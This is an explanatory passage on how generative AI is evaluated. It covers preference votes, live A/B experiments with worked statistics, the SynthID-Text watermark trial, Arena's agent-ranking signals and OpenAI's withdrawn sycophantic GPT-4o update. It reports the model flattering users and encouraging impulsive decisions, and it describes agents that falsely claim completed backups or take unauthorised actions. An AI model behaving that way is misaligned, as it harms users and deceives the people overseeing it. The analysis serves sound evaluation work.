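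Collecting more votes also doesn't make 282 prompts representative of everything people ask for. A session of up to three choices took voters 12.5 seconds on average, which is enough time to form a first impression but hardly enough to count fingers or check a reflection. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, argue that evaluations of image and video models often overestimate progress because they reward visual appeal more than correct structure or cause and effect.

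The two researchers work for Rapidata, which collected the votes and sells the service. Its voters came from a wider range of places than those in most laboratory tests, although Africa was overrepresented and Asia and North America were underrepresented. For a company that wants to know which of several pictures people around the world find most attractive at a glance, these votes are better evidence than those of an arena's self-selected visitors.

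### How a live A/B experiment works

In a live A/B experiment, people use the product as they normally would, whereas arena visitors and crowdworkers know they are judging. Software randomly assigns each user to one version and keeps them on it, while both versions run at the same time. Random assignment matters because users who volunteer for a new version may be more enthusiastic than the rest.

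The company then compares outcomes such as thumbs-up clicks, return visits or purchases. It should choose the main outcome and the end date beforehand. If it checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, on average one will look significant by chance.

Suppose the company with the new text-to-speech voice assigns 20,000 users to each version. The next day, 8,000 users of the old voice return (40.0%) and 8,240 users of the new one (41.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

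(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users. The standard error, the square root in the formula, is 0.49 percentage points, so the interval is 1.2 ± 0.96, or about 0.2 to 2.2 points. The new voice probably brings people back more often, but the effect could be very small.

Live experiments need far more people than preference tests. With 80% power, detecting a rise in the return rate from 40% to 41% takes about 37,600 users per group, while detecting a 60–40 preference takes 196 votes. Whether someone returns depends mostly on their job, mood and free time. Each user hears only one voice, so these differences between users don't cancel out as they do when the same person compares both voices.

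A live product experiment covers the whole product, including the delays and prolonged use that tests with short, prepared clips leave out. But the result doesn't show why behaviour changed. If users send more messages to a new chatbot, they may enjoy it more, or they may need several attempts to get a usable answer. When the same users supply many outcomes, the analyst has to treat the user as the unit of analysis, as with listeners in a listening test.

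In June 2026, Arena began ranking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and encountered similar problems of interpretation. The ranking uses signals from real sessions, such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. One signal, "steerability", measured how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Agents therefore had more chances to score when they made more mistakes, and earned no credit for getting everything right the first time. Arena changed the formula in September. In October it revised another signal, which had measured how quickly agents recovered from failed commands but left out sessions without failures.

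### A watermark in 20 million answers

Google tested whether users would notice a watermark in the text of its chatbot Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word at random, weighted by probability. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and runs a knockout tournament between them, with a secret key determining the winners. The text then contains slightly more of the words that tend to win under that key than chance would produce, and software with the key can detect the excess. Averaged over the random numbers involved, each word stays exactly as likely as before, so in theory quality should not suffer.

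In the live experiment, Google sent a random share of requests to the watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million answers. The share of rating clicks that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01% between the two models, and the share that were thumbs-down differed by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was significant. The two shares must add up to 100%, so the two differences count as a single result.

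The relevant sample size is the number of clicks, which the paper does not report, rather than the 20 million answers. If users had rated 1% of the answers, the 200,000 clicks would have given a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That would still be strong evidence against a large effect on users' approval. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance would have made the claim precise.

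Google randomly assigned each request, rather than each user, to one of the two models, so one person could receive both kinds of answer. This design can measure reactions to single answers, but not whether a watermark affects how often people return. It also can't detect a change that appears only across many answers. Dathathri and colleagues report that their chosen setting somewhat reduces the variety of answers to the same prompt. Someone who asks for ten story ideas might eventually notice this, but a person rating one answer would not.

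The researchers also ran a controlled preference test with a smaller open model. Raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions, judging grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and showed no significant preference on any of them. If there had been no ties among the 3,000 judgements, the test could have detected a preference of about 53–47. The agreement between the two results is better evidence than either alone, because the live trial covered realistic requests at scale, while raters in the smaller test separately judged qualities that a thumbs-up combines.

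### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

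OpenAI's automatic tests mostly gave good results. A small live experiment measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the version because of the users' reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

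OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger experiment would probably have strengthened the mistaken case for the update, because users seemed to like the new version. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because people sometimes reward agreement. The live experiment measured the result with the same kind of click, so it was poorly suited to reveal that the training had gone wrong.

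OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer experiment might have helped if people grew tired of the flattery. But someone whose anger a chatbot feeds may return more often, and an experiment that measures return visits would then count the harm as a success. OpenAI has published no figures from the experiment, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the outcomes were unfavorable.

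The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when live experiments look good. A direct test could give the model bad plans, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and have experts count how often it approves. Experts know which answers would be dangerous, and their count doesn't depend on whether they like the answers.

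Other harms are missing from the data because users don't notice them. An agent that falsely reports backing up a company's files may get a thumbs-up, and the user may not find out until a disk fails months later. In October 2026, Arena introduced an "Alignment Index" that checks real sessions for such failures, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. The index supplements users' reactions with a check of what the agent did, but it covers only the kinds of failure on its list.
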